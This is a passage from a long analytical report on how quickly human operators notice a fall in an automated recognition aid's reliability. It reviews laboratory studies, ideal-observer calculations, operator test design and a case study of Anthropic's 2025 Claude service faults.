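Tan and colleagues define the detection threshold as the loss that a participant has a 50 percent chance of reporting, which is −*a*/*b*. After 100 trials, the threshold was 4.6 points for the 90 percent aid and 2.5 points for the 75 percent aid. After 40 trials, it was about 10 points for both. The thresholds after 20 trials, 16 and 18 points, are extrapolated from the curves, because no participant experienced a loss of more than 10 points.

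### Reports of failure when nothing had changed

A typical participant using the 75 percent aid had a 31 percent chance of reporting a failure that hadn't happened, so a small loss was enough to raise the total chance of a report to 50 percent. The lower threshold for this aid therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people notice smaller losses in a less reliable aid. False reports also accumulate, which is partly why the threshold falls over time. If the trend for the 75 percent aid continued, its threshold would reach zero after about 150 trials, when a typical participant would have a 50 percent chance of having reported a failure even if the aid hadn't changed.

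The ranking reverses when reports after a loss are compared with reports after no loss. After 100 trials with the 90 percent aid, a report was 6.4 times as likely if there had been a 5-point loss as if there had been none. With the 75 percent aid, it was only about twice as likely. People therefore distinguished a changed aid from an unchanged one better when the aid started out more reliable. This is expected, since 100 outcomes provide 1.2 nats of evidence for a fall from 90 to 85 percent but only about 0.6 nats for a fall from 75 to 70.

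Even 1.2 nats is weak evidence, because the record is typically only about 3.4 times as probable if the aid is 85 percent reliable as it is if the aid is 90 percent reliable. If reliability falls to 80 percent, 100 outcomes provide 4.4 nats, and the record is typically about 85 times as probable as it would be at 90 percent. A supervisor should therefore be much more cautious about reports of a 5-point loss than about reports of a 10-point loss.

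Operators' reports of a loss are also less likely to be correct when losses are rare. Two thirds of the scenarios in the experiment included a loss, which is probably a far higher share than operators would meet in service. If a 5-point loss affected one in every twenty stretches of 100 outcomes, and operators behaved like the typical participant, about one report in four would be correct with the 90 percent aid and about one in ten with the 75 percent aid.

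### How close participants came to the best possible performance

Typical participants made half of their reports of a 10-point loss in the 90 percent aid within about 40 trials, sooner than the ideal observer's average of 62 outcomes. But the ideal observer has to allow for a change at any time, while a loss in this experiment was probably present from the first monitored trial. It is fairer to compare participants with someone who knows the starting reliability and simply counts errors over the 100 trials.

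Suppose this person reports a change whenever there are 15 or more errors. If errors are independent, this rule will produce a false report in 7 percent of unchanged scenarios and catch 54 percent of the 5-point losses and 92 percent of the 10-point losses. No other rule can catch more losses without also producing more false reports. The typical participant did almost the same, with false reports in 9 percent of unchanged scenarios, and caught 55 percent of the 5-point losses and 94 percent of the 10-point losses.

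That is surprisingly good for people who had to learn the starting reliability from about 60 trials, though the design may have helped them. Tan and colleagues describe the error cues as only partly random. If the number of errors in each scenario was fixed, an unchanged aid could never have made 15 errors in 100 trials by chance, and false reports would have been easier to avoid. Participants also met the same two starting reliabilities repeatedly, so they could have learned them over several scenarios.

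People also differed widely from the typical participant. With the 90 percent aid, someone one standard deviation readier than average to press the button had a 39 percent chance of reporting a failure when nothing had changed, and an 89 percent chance after a 5-point loss. For someone one standard deviation less ready than average, the chances were 1 and 16 percent. The fitted model estimates that, averaged over everyone, participants reported a failure 18 percent of the time when nothing had changed and caught 53 percent of the 5-point losses. A person who counted errors and accepted the same share of false reports would catch about 73 percent. As a group, participants fell well short of the best possible performance because some reported too readily and others hardly at all.

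The analysis can't show whether some people were also better at telling a real loss from bad luck, because the model gives everyone the same *b*. The analysis also combines false alarms and misses, so it doesn't show which kind of error makes a loss easier to notice.

The published margins of error are probably too narrow, including the 95 percent interval of 3.5 to 5.6 points for the 4.6-point threshold. That interval comes from 3,600 records, five from each of 720 scenarios. The five records overlap, because a person who has pressed the button by trial 40 also counts as having pressed it by trials 60, 80 and 100. The model allows for differences between people but not for this overlap.

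### Judging a robot after a handful of observations

Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, also measured whether people noticed changes in reliability, but used much larger changes. Twenty students watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort one object every four seconds into one of two bins. The robot put 25, 50 or 75 percent of the objects in the correct bin. When the students felt that they understood how accurate it was, they pressed a button, and the robot's accuracy then either stayed the same or instantly changed to one of the other levels. They pressed again when they noticed a change, and a third time when they were confident about the new level. Finally, they reported whether accuracy had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

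Participants answered correctly in 67 percent of trials with a 50-point change, 48 percent of trials with a 25-point change, and 36 percent of trials with no change. Random guessing among the three answers would have been correct a third of the time. When there was no change, participants reported one nearly two thirds of the time.

The median participant felt confident about the new level after only five to seven objects, and larger changes did not produce significantly faster decisions. Seven objects provide about 1 nat of evidence for a fall from 75 to 50 percent, slightly less than 100 outcomes provide for the fall from 90 to 85 percent in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

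Furuya and colleagues compared the participants with a rule that counts successes over the same number of objects. When accuracy rose from 50 to 75 percent, for example, the rule would detect the increase 83 percent of the time, but participants detected it only 50 percent of the time, so they made poor use of what they saw. When nothing changed, the rule would be right only 31 to 36 percent of the time, no better than the participants. Nobody can reliably rule out a change after so few observations, so the participants' more basic mistake was to stop watching too soon. Those who watched for longer were right more often, though they may have been more careful people.

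In Tan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the typical participant hardly ever made a false report in the first 20 trials. The procedures may explain the difference. Furuya's participants triggered each possible change themselves, so they knew when to look for one, and each trial ended once they had answered, which rewarded a quick decision. Tan's participants were looking for a lasting loss of reliability while also checking the aid's outputs. A detection threshold therefore depends on the task and instructions as well as people's ability, so an organisation can't simply apply a published threshold to its own operators.

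### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Many more studies have asked people how much they trust an automated aid than whether they think it has changed. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people decide whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange, with a recommendation from an aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability fell from 100 to 50 percent for one group and rose from 50 to 100 percent for another, changing by ten points every 50 trials.

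Trust fell in the first group, as it should have, but also in the second group, whose aid was improving. In a further experiment, trust rose as the aid improved from 70 to 100 percent. The researchers conclude that trust is hard to regain once people have used an unreliable system. A supervisor who took falling trust as a sign that people had noticed a decline would have been right only about the first group.

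The participants saw each image for 1.2 seconds, its two colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49, and nobody told them whether the aid had been right. They could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with their own uncertain impression.

Trust also depends on more than the aid's reliability. In an experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people tried to recognise an image, first alone and then with an aid's recommendation, and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. An error by the aid reduced trust more if the person's final answer was also wrong. Two operators who see the same errors could therefore report different levels of trust because only one of them corrected the errors.

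Even when trust follows an aid's reliability, this may not help people catch the aid's mistakes. *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) examined whether people whose trust more closely matched an aid's reliability also performed better. The aid's reliability moved between 80 and 95 percent, in steps of five points from one block of trials to the next. The closeness of the match had very little to do with how well people performed or how often they caught the aid's failures. The study measured trust and the detection of individual failures, but not whether people noticed that the aid's overall reliability had changed.

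### When ratings stay the same

Asking people to estimate an aid's reliability measures adjustment more directly than asking about trust. The study that applied the delta rule to automated advice used estimates from 240 people who were classifying ships. After each ship, participants learned whether the advice had been right and then estimated the chance that the next advice would be.

The best-fitting model overall was a delta rule with two learning rates, which produce a slow estimate and a fast one. The model normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a set amount. In a sudden drop like case A, the fast estimate falls first, and the difference soon exceeds that amount. In case B, the two estimates stay close together, so the model may never switch.

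This model fitted best in seven of the eight groups, but individuals varied a lot. Among people whose data clearly favoured one model, 7 to 47 percent, depending on the group, best matched a model that never changes its estimate. This was particularly common in a group whose aid's reliability fell from 90 to 70 percent for 40 ships and then recovered. Those 40 outcomes provided about 6 nats of evidence, which is more than case A provides in 100 outcomes, so a lack of evidence can't explain the result.

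However, as in the slider experiments, a rating can stay the same while the person's opinion changes. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) analysed 7,200 ratings from 240 people who used an AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI was right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67 percent of cases, they gave exactly the same rating as before.

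Overall, ratings changed by about half as much as a Bayesian calculation would require. When the researchers counted only the ratings that changed, the average change was about 95 percent of the Bayesian amount. They warn that this doesn't make people nearly perfect learners, because excluding unchanged ratings is bound to make people look more responsive.

Some people who left their rating alone had evidently learned little. Those who never changed it in all 30 trials received feedback just as surprising as everyone else's, but by the end their ratings were on average 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for the others. The study measured stated beliefs about the AI and, to a lesser extent, how often people used its answers. It did not test whether people noticed a loss of reliability.

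In *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026), a hidden observer added flaws to a chatbot's answers without telling the 15 people using it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. Software estimated each person's trust mostly from whether they accepted the chatbot's answers and partly from their ratings, so the estimate mixes reliance with trust. In 16 of 25 cases, the estimate did not change after the chatbot got worse. A standard warning to verify the output, by itself, left the estimate unchanged in 21 of the 26 steps where the software classified people as trusting the chatbot too much.

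A person can notice a flaw and still accept an answer that is good enough for the task, so these results may not show that people missed obvious problems. The flaws also affected individual answers, and the chatbot often improved again when the observer corrected it. Ding and colleagues ran the study to test how well their software worked, and say they did not design it to establish causes or represent users in general.

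People can learn much faster when the signal is strong and the feedback is complete. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to use only an AI's confidence score to predict whether its answer was right. The AI was right half the time. With immediate feedback, participants improved from 55–62 percent correct to 86–88 percent within 50 trials, whether the AI's scores were accurate, too high or too low. But when a high score meant the AI was probably wrong, 44 percent of participants failed to learn this.

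The meaning of the scores didn't change during the session, so this experiment measured learning rather than noticing. If an update changed what a recognition aid's scores meant, operators would face a similar but harder task, because they would also have to unlearn an old habit.

### How to test one's own operators

None of these experiments used a military recognition aid, so an organisation that wants to know what its operators would notice has to test them with its own aid. It should decide what rate of false alarms is acceptable before testing, because operators who report changes more readily catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

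Suppose operators are allowed one false report per ten unchanged sessions of 100 outcomes, which is about the typical participant's rate with Tan's 90 percent aid. Operators can learn to stay within this limit through practice sessions, if they are told at the end of each one whether the aid changed. Checking that they stay within it takes many unchanged sessions, because an operator whose true rate was exactly 10 percent would still complete 29 of them without a false report about one time in twenty.

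At least half of the sessions should have no change, and operators should have no way to tell in advance which ones do. When there is a change, it should begin at an unpredictable point, after the operator has had time to learn the aid's starting reliability. A report made before the change begins is a false alarm, even though the aid gets worse later in the session.

The test should vary the size and speed of the loss separately, which Liang and colleagues' experiment on predicting numbers did not do. Five kinds of session would be enough:

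- no change
- a 10-point loss all at once
- a 10-point loss spread over 500 outcomes
- a 20-point loss all at once
- a 20-point loss spread over 500 outcomes

Sessions that test a gradual loss must be long, because even an ideal observer needs several hundred outcomes to detect the decline in case B. At ten seconds per outcome, 600 outcomes take 100 minutes. Fitting the decline into 100 outcomes would save time but test a change five times as fast as the one of interest.

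Delays after sudden and gradual losses are also hard to compare directly. An operator who reports a sudden 10-point loss after 100 outcomes has let about ten extra errors pass, while one who takes 300 outcomes to report the gradual loss has let about nine pass. The number of extra errors before a report therefore measures the harm better than the delay does.

Recorded outputs from two real versions of the aid make better test material than randomly generated errors, because real errors tend to cluster. The organisation should also run the ideal observer on the same records. If the ideal observer needs 150 outcomes to detect a change in a particular record, an operator who needs 160 has done well.

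Operators need a separate way to report that they have noticed a change, such as a button that means "I think the aid has changed". Experimenters can also log which labels the operator accepts and ask for an estimate of the aid's reliability, but these should be separate measurements. Asking about reliability every few minutes may itself prompt people to look for a change. It's also worth giving each operator a first session in which nobody mentions that the aid might change, since Forsgren and colleagues found that telling people about possible changes can greatly improve their estimates. Each operator can do this only once, because afterwards they will know what to expect.

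### Operators who never report a change

Suppose 30 operators each have one session that continues for 200 outcomes after a 10-point loss of reliability. Twenty-four report the change, after an average of 70 outcomes, and six don't report it before the session ends. Leaving out those six would make the group look faster at noticing than it is. Counting each of them as 200 raises the average to 96, but this is still too low, because they would have needed more than 200 outcomes and might never have noticed.

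Statisticians call such observations censored, meaning that the true delay is known only to exceed some value. The median still works well with censored data when all sessions have the same length. With 30 operators, it lies between the fifteenth and sixteenth shortest delays, and both are known even though six operators never reported a change.

If some sessions stop early, the usual method is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. The share of operators who have not yet reported after *t* outcomes is

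*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ is the number of operators who report at a given point and *n*ᵢ is the number still watching just before it. The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all such points up to *t*. For example, suppose that two of ten operators report after 40 outcomes, one session breaks down after 50, and one of the remaining seven operators reports after 60. The share who have not reported is then 8/10 × 6/7, or 69 percent. The operator whose session broke down counts as still watching up to outcome 50 and drops out of the calculation after that.

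If an operator gives a false alarm before the change, it's better to record it and let the session continue so that the operator can report again. If the session ended there, researchers couldn't learn how quickly that person would have noticed the real change.

### How precise the result is

In the example, 24 of 30 operators (80 percent) detected the change, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval of about 61 to 92 percent. An organisation that requires at least three quarters of its operators to notice such a loss could not claim to have shown that they do, because the interval includes values below 75 percent. Even if 96 of 120 operators detected the change, the interval would run from about 72 to 87 percent and still extend slightly below the requirement.

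The detection rate also has to be compared with the rate of reports in sessions without a change. Suppose 6 of the 30 operators, or 20 percent, report a change in such a session. If the same share would have reported one in the session with a change whatever the aid did, only some of the 80 percent who reported it did so because they noticed it. Among the operators who would not have reported a change anyway, (80 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 75 percent, noticed it. This correction is rough because it assumes that false reports and noticing are independent. The false-report rate is also uncertain, with an interval from about 8 to 39 percent.

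Running more sessions with the same people helps less than testing more people. Thirty operators who each complete four sessions with a change produce 120 results, but an operator who is reluctant to report in one session will probably be reluctant in the others. With differences between people as large as those in Tan and colleagues' experiment, the 120 results would provide only about as much information as single sessions from 60 different operators.

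## Adjusting laboratory results to operational conditions

Participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment could check the aid's individual outputs and had a button for reporting a failure. Operators in the field learn fewer outcomes, overlook some errors and often share the aid with other crews. The corrections below start from the first-order delay of 156 outcomes for case A, the overnight drop from 90 to 80 percent, because that figure is easy to scale. Using the more accurate estimate of 62 outcomes would shorten most of the results by about three fifths.

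### When most outcomes stay unknown

If a patrol or a second camera verifies one output in 20, chosen at random, it takes about 3,100 outputs to collect 156 outcomes. At 40 outputs a shift, that is 78 shifts, or 31 by the closer estimate. Over the 78 shifts, the aid makes about 310 more errors than it would have before the update, and the operator learns of about 16 of them.

Late feedback does less harm than missing feedback. If a patrol's report always arrives ten shifts after the label, the operator notices the change ten shifts later but doesn't need to see more outcomes to notice it.

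Sparse feedback also makes the detection delays for gradual and abrupt changes more similar. Suppose reliability falls from 90 to 80 percent over 500 outputs, or about 12 shifts, and then stays there. The operator learns only 25 outcomes during the decline, which provide about 0.4 nats of evidence. Nearly all the evidence comes afterwards, so the delay is about 86 shifts, compared with 78 for an abrupt drop.

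An online experiment with 427 people tested whether missing feedback makes it harder to follow changing probabilities. Each person chose 160 times between two buttons. The riskier button gave 9 points or took away 3, and the safer one gave 7 or took away 1. The chances of the high payoffs changed without warning, four or eight times per session on average. After each choice, 177 people saw the results of both buttons, while the other 250 saw only the result of the button they chose.

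When one button was better than the other, the two groups earned about the same, but neither did well. Just before the next change, when people had had the most time to find the better button, they chose it only 55 percent of the time.

The group with full feedback made poor use of it. They decided whether to switch mainly by looking at the riskier button's latest payoff, whichever button they had chosen. People with partial feedback compared their latest payoff with what the other button had paid when they last tried it. Extra outcomes mainly help people who add them up over time rather than react to the latest one. Seeing both payoffs did help in Konstantinidis and colleagues' experiment, however.

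The result therefore only weakly supports the idea that operators can manage without feedback, because even the group with partial feedback learned one outcome in every round, while the operator above learns one in 20.

### Checking only what the aid flags

The figure of 78 shifts applies if patrols choose vehicles to check at random. In practice, a patrol is more likely to visit a vehicle that the aid has labelled "military" than one labelled "civilian". Visits to vehicles labelled "military" can reveal false alarms but not misses, which are military vehicles that the aid has labelled "civilian".

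The table gives counts for 1,000 vehicles, of which 200 are military. The first column shows the vehicle aid's results before any change. In the second, a faulty update removes half of the aid's "military" labels, both correct and incorrect. In the third, an update makes the aid mislabel 100 more civilian vehicles.

| Per 1,000 vehicles | Before | Half the flags lost | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
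| Military, flagged (correct) | 140 | 70 | 140 |
| Civilian, flagged (false alarm) | 40 | 20 | 140 |
| Military, not flagged (miss) | 60 | 130 | 60 |
| Civilian, not flagged (correct) | 760 | 780 | 660 |
| Reliability | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 22% | 22% | 50% |

After the first faulty update, the aid misses more than twice as many military vehicles, but the share of its flags that are wrong stays at 22 percent. A patrol that visits every flagged vehicle therefore cannot detect the change from that percentage, no matter how many flags it checks.

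The number of flags falls from 180 to 90 per 1,000 vehicles. An operator who knew that traffic had not changed could detect the loss from this drop after about 210 vehicles, or five shifts, without any verification. But a quieter sector would also produce fewer flags, and operators seldom know how many military vehicles they should be seeing. Checking unflagged vehicles, for example in a random audit, would distinguish between the two causes. The share of unflagged vehicles with a wrong label rises from 7 to 14 percent, which takes about 240 checks to detect.

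For the update that adds false alarms, checking only flags is more efficient than checking at random. The share of wrong flags rises from 22 to 50 percent, and about 37 checks are enough to detect this. How selective verification affects the delay therefore depends on which kind of error the update increased.

Selective verification also distorts an operator's opinion of an aid that hasn't changed. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had people search 300 mammograms for cancer with the help of a simulated aid that classified 67 percent of them correctly. The aid flagged 110 images, 90 of which contained no cancer, and missed cancer in 10 of the 190 it left unflagged. Someone who verified only the flagged images would find the aid wrong 82 percent of the time, while someone who verified only the unflagged images would find it wrong about 5 percent of the time.

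The 152 participants, who were not medical experts, relied too much on the aid when it was wrong. They missed fewer cancers when the aid gave a definite message but did not label images it classified as clear than when it labelled every image. If this carries over to drone video, an aid that labels every unflagged vehicle "civilian" may discourage operators from checking those vehicles, which include any it has missed.

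### Rare targets

An operator who verifies labels by looking at the image will overlook some of the aid's errors, and people overlook a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using searches that resembled baggage screening and tumour detection. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that study missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

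People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people did this without becoming less able to tell targets from other objects. Professional radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

Feedback may make this worse. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that no target was present, which seems to make people more reluctant to report one. In one set of experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, both novices and experts became more reluctant to report rare cells when they got feedback on each answer, but not reliably so when they got none. An operator needs feedback to learn how reliable the aid is, but the same feedback could make the operator more likely to miss a rare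 military vehicle.

Overlooked errors make the record less informative. If the operator recognises only some of the aid's errors and counts the rest as correct labels, the delay in case A grows as follows:

| Share of the aid's errors that the operator recognises | Errors counted per 100 labels, before and after the update | Labels checked before the change is detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 and 20 | 156 |
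| 93% | 9.3 and 18.6 | 169 |
| 70% | 7 and 14 | 232 |
| 50% | 5 and 10 | 334 |

The second and third rows use the miss rates from the search experiments. The 30 percent rate is probably too high for case A as a whole, since the aid gets one label in ten wrong even before the update, rather than one in a hundred. That rate is more realistic for the aid's misses in a sector with very little military traffic.

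In such a sector, the rarity of military vehicles also delays detection more directly. Suppose an update raises the share of military vehicles that the aid misses from 30 to 60 percent. Detecting this change requires the outcomes of about 36 military vehicles. If one vehicle in five is military, 36 of them appear in 180 outputs, or under five shifts. If only one in a hundred is military, the same number takes 3,600 outputs, or 90 shifts, even when the operator learns every outcome and recognises every error.

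### Other work, and an aid that has always been steady

Operators usually have other work to do while judging an aid. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested how well people catch an automated system's failures in that situation. Twenty-four adults used a flight simulation in which they kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks. Meanwhile, an automated routine monitored four gauges and corrected any malfunction it detected. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had about ten seconds to spot the problem.

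Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half of the participants, the routine caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The researchers told everyone that the routine was not completely reliable but asked them to concentrate on the other two tasks.

The two groups did about equally well in the first block. After the fourth block, people with the alternating routine were catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions the routine missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Whether the constant routine was good or bad made no significant difference, so the rarity of failures alone does not explain that group's poor detection. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. The constant group then improved but never caught up with the other group.

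*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people. Apparently in one of these, a difference in how well people caught failures under constant and alternating reliability emerged after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Laboratory results from people with a single task may therefore be much too optimistic for a busy crew.

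These experiments measured whether people caught individual failures, and nobody asked them whether the routine had become better or worse. The results still matter for noticing a change, because an operator who doesn't catch errors can't count them. In case A, the operator has long used an aid with constant reliability before the update, and people checked least well in that condition. If the operator recognises only half of the errors by then, the delay is 334 labels instead of 156.

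A falling recognition rate could hide the change entirely. If an update doubled the error rate from ten to twenty per hundred labels, an operator who recognised every error before the update but only half of them afterwards would count ten per hundred both times.

More recent work suggests that aids that direct attention carry a particular risk. In an air traffic control simulation with 192 participants, one kind of automation highlighted aircraft in conflict for people to resolve, while another resolved the conflict itself. Each failed once. The share of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with highlighting alone than with automatic resolution alone. Participants seem to have relied on the highlights to decide where to look. A recognition aid that draws a shape around a vehicle works in a similar way, though the simulation tested a single failure rather than a lasting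 loss of reliability.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 active-duty military aviators a later version of the same kind of flight task, with automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable. The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when their mental workload was higher. Their self-reported trust in the automation did not predict how they used it. The experiment measured reliance, not whether the aviators noticed a difference in reliability, but it suggests that operators rely on an aid more when they have the least time to check it.

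Busy operators may also stop learning about the aid for a while. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* raises this possibility, although its own participants had only one task. If an operator misses a random half of the outcomes, the delay doubles to 312. It could more than double if the aid does worst during the busiest hours, because the operator would then miss the most informative outcomes.

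### When several crews share an aid

When crews rotate, each sees only part of the evidence. Suppose three crews take turns with the aid in case A, and each learns two outcomes per shift it works. Each crew needs 78 of its own shifts to collect 156 outcomes, which takes 234 shifts in all. If the crews keep one shared record, together they collect 156 outcomes in 78 shifts. One crew may be lucky and report the change early, but nobody can count on that.

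Crews have to pool counts rather than opinions. Suppose each of three crews has seen 10 errors in 52 outcomes. That record is about 7 times as probable if the aid is 80 percent accurate as if it is 90 percent accurate, which is little reason for concern when changes are rare. The crews might therefore all tell each other that the aid seems much as usual. Yet their combined record of 30 errors in 156 outcomes is about 385 times as probable if the aid is 80 percent accurate.

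These corrections multiply. If the crews keep separate records, learn one outcome in 20 and recognise 70 percent of the errors, each crew needs 232 outcomes, and the delay grows to about 350 shifts, or nearly four months at three shifts a day. With a shared record, the delay is about 116 shifts, or less than six weeks.

Pooling can also weaken the evidence when the crews use different copies of the aid. If only one of three crews has received the faulty update, the overall error rate rises from 10 percent to 13.3 percent. Detecting that rise takes about 1,220 pooled outcomes. The affected crew needs only 156 of its own, which it would have by the time all three crews had collected 468. A shared record should therefore include the version of the aid that produced each label, so that the outcomes for each version can be counted separately.

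Crew rotation can also hide a change. A crew that arrives after the update learns to use the aid at 80 percent and has no reason to think this is unusual. Unless the previous crew left figures, the new crew can detect only later changes, however much it counts.

### Bad weeks and new missions

The delays above also do not account for errors clustering. Suppose an unchanged 90 percent aid produces 100 verified labels a week. If the labels are independent, 20 or more will be wrong in only about one week in 500. But suppose the 100 labels come from 20 vehicles, and the aid labels each vehicle five times and gets all five labels right or all five wrong. The average is still ten errors a week, but 20 or more now occur in about 13 percent of weeks.

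An operator who has learned this may dismiss a really bad week as bad luck, while one who hasn't will raise many false alarms. Counting each vehicle only once reduces false alarms, but the 156 outcomes then require 780 verified labels, at five per vehicle.

Changes of mission cause a similar confusion that lasts longer. Moving to a sector with more military traffic can make a working aid look faulty, and moving to one with less can hide a fault. Suppose an update lowers the aid's accuracy from 95 to 90 percent on civilian vehicles and from 70 to 50 percent on military ones. In the old sector, where 20 percent of the traffic was military, reliability would drop from 90 to 82 percent. If the unit moves to a sector with no military traffic when the update arrives, reliability stays at 90 percent, and the unit would discover the fault only when military vehicles appeared.

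To tell whether a change in results comes from the aid or the mission, operators have to compare missions of the same type, such as this month's flights over a town with last month's. If only a quarter of the flights are over towns, that comparison takes four times as long, unless somebody combines the evidence from all mission types, which people are unlikely to do in their heads.

### How users noticed faults in a commercial language model

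A civilian case from 2025 shows many of these difficulties at once. Between August and early September, three faults intermittently worsened the answers of Claude, a language model that Anthropic develops and serves to millions of users. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company found them.

The first fault began on August 5, when the company's systems started sending about 0.8 percent of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or caused obvious errors in code. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed requests made the first fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

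Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Engineers deployed a fix for the first fault on September 4, a month after it began. On September 9, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted a company notice giving users the dates of that fault and one other.

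The theory predicts this early difficulty. Suppose users are normally dissatisfied with 10 percent of answers, but with 50 percent of answers from the wrong servers. When the fault affects 0.8 percent of requests, dissatisfaction rises to 10.3 percent, and detecting the change takes about 120,000 rated answers. When the fault affects 16 percent of requests, dissatisfaction rises to 16.4 percent, and about 355 rated answers are enough.

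Individual users had very different experiences, so their complaints seemed to contradict one another. Once a wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-up questions too. On the assumptions above, a user who stayed on such a server would have enough evidence of a change after about 14 answers, while a colleague on a normal server would see nothing wrong. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's platform, the fault never affected more than 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

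Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks failed. Its tests did not capture the problem users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and one could spoil an answer and then disappear when somebody repeated the request. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change, which had seemed routine.

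Users as a group noticed that something was wrong before the company knew what it was. But we can't tell from this case how good any one user was at noticing, because the company didn't publish the number of reports, and nobody knows how many affected users noticed nothing or how many complaints came from people whose answers were normal. Some of the earliest complaints may have been unrelated to the first fault, since it affected fewer than one request in a hundred.

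A military unit would have a harder time noticing a fault than Claude's users did in most respects. Those users could often check an answer directly, for example by running the code, and anyone could see that Thai characters didn't belong in an English reply. The word "civilian" beside a vehicle looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A very large number of Claude's users also complained to one company, many of them publicly, while a drone unit has only a few operators, and secrecy may keep them from sharing their experiences with other units that use the same aid. The unit's one advantage is that a fault in its copy of the aid may affect every label, in which case its operators' reports would agree.

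## Announcing a version change

Claude's users had to work out for themselves that something had changed, and roughly when. An operator who is told about a new version knows when any loss of reliability from the update must have begun, and so when to start counting errors. The operator also has more reason to suspect a loss than before the update, because updates sometimes go wrong.

### What the date is worth

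Suppose the vehicle aid gets a new version on June 1 and the briefing mentions it. The old version was 90 percent reliable, and the operator thinks the new one is equally likely to be 80 or 90 percent reliable, so the odds of a drop start at 1 to 1. Each error then doubles the odds, and each correct label multiplies them by 8/9. After 10 errors in 49 outcomes, the odds are about 10 to 1 that reliability has fallen. With only 5 errors in 49 outcomes, the odds are between 5 and 6 to 1 that reliability hasn't fallen.

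If reliability has fallen to 80 percent, it takes about 52 outcomes on average to get from even odds to 10 to 1, because that requires ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and each outcome provides 0.0444. The figure without notice is 156 because it uses a threshold of 1,000 to 1, which keeps false alarms rare for an observer who must watch indefinitely. An operator who knew the date of the change but still required 1,000 to 1 would also need 156 outcomes, because notice doesn't make any single outcome more informative.

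Comparing the delays at the same rate of false alarms is fairer. If the new version is as good as the old one, an operator who waits for odds of 10 to 1 has at most a one in ten chance of ever reporting a drop. With a new version every 600 outcomes, that is at most one false alarm per 6,000 outcomes on average. At the same rate, an ideal observer who is not told of the change would need about 100 outcomes to detect the drop, by the closer estimate. Knowing the date of the change therefore roughly halves the delay, from five days to two and a half at 20 outcomes a day.

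Starting at even odds may be too pessimistic. If only one update in ten causes a drop this large, the operator starts at 9 to 1 against a drop and needs about 101 outcomes to reach 10 to 1 in favour. A unit that records how past updates turned out can choose realistic starting odds. Operators are unlikely to make this adjustment by instinct because of system neglect.

A date is also of little use if updates come too often. With daily updates and 20 outcomes a day, each version provides only about 0.9 nats of evidence before the next one replaces it, which moves even odds to about 2.4 to 1. Operators then can't judge a version by counting outcomes, so they depend on the notice's description of it.

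Announcing a change saves less time when the change is gradual. Suppose maintenance staff warn that snow may reduce the aid's accuracy from November 1, and reliability then falls as in case B. An operator who starts from even odds that accuracy is declining, and knows how fast the decline would be, needs about 330 outcomes to reach 10 to 1, because the first few hundred provide little evidence.

### When the notice gives the new error rates

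A notice can also state the new version's reliability, so that the operator doesn't have to estimate it by counting outcomes. An operator who is told that the new version is 80 percent reliable can act on that figure from the first label. A supplier that tests the new version on 1,000 vehicles can measure a reliability of 80 percent to within about 2.5 percentage points. An operator who learns 20 outcomes a day would need 50 days to see that many outcomes.

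The reliability figure is useful only if it holds where the operator works. Overall reliability depends on the mix of vehicles, so a figure from tests with little military traffic would be wrong for a sector with more. If the supplier gave separate figures for military and civilian vehicles, the unit could calculate the total for its own sector, though these could also be wrong if the supplier tested on different terrain or with a different camera.

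Operators can check a stated rate by counting errors as before. If the notice gives an accuracy of 90 percent and the aid makes 10 errors in its first 49 outcomes, the unit should ask the supplier which images it used to test the aid.

### How a more accurate version can make results worse

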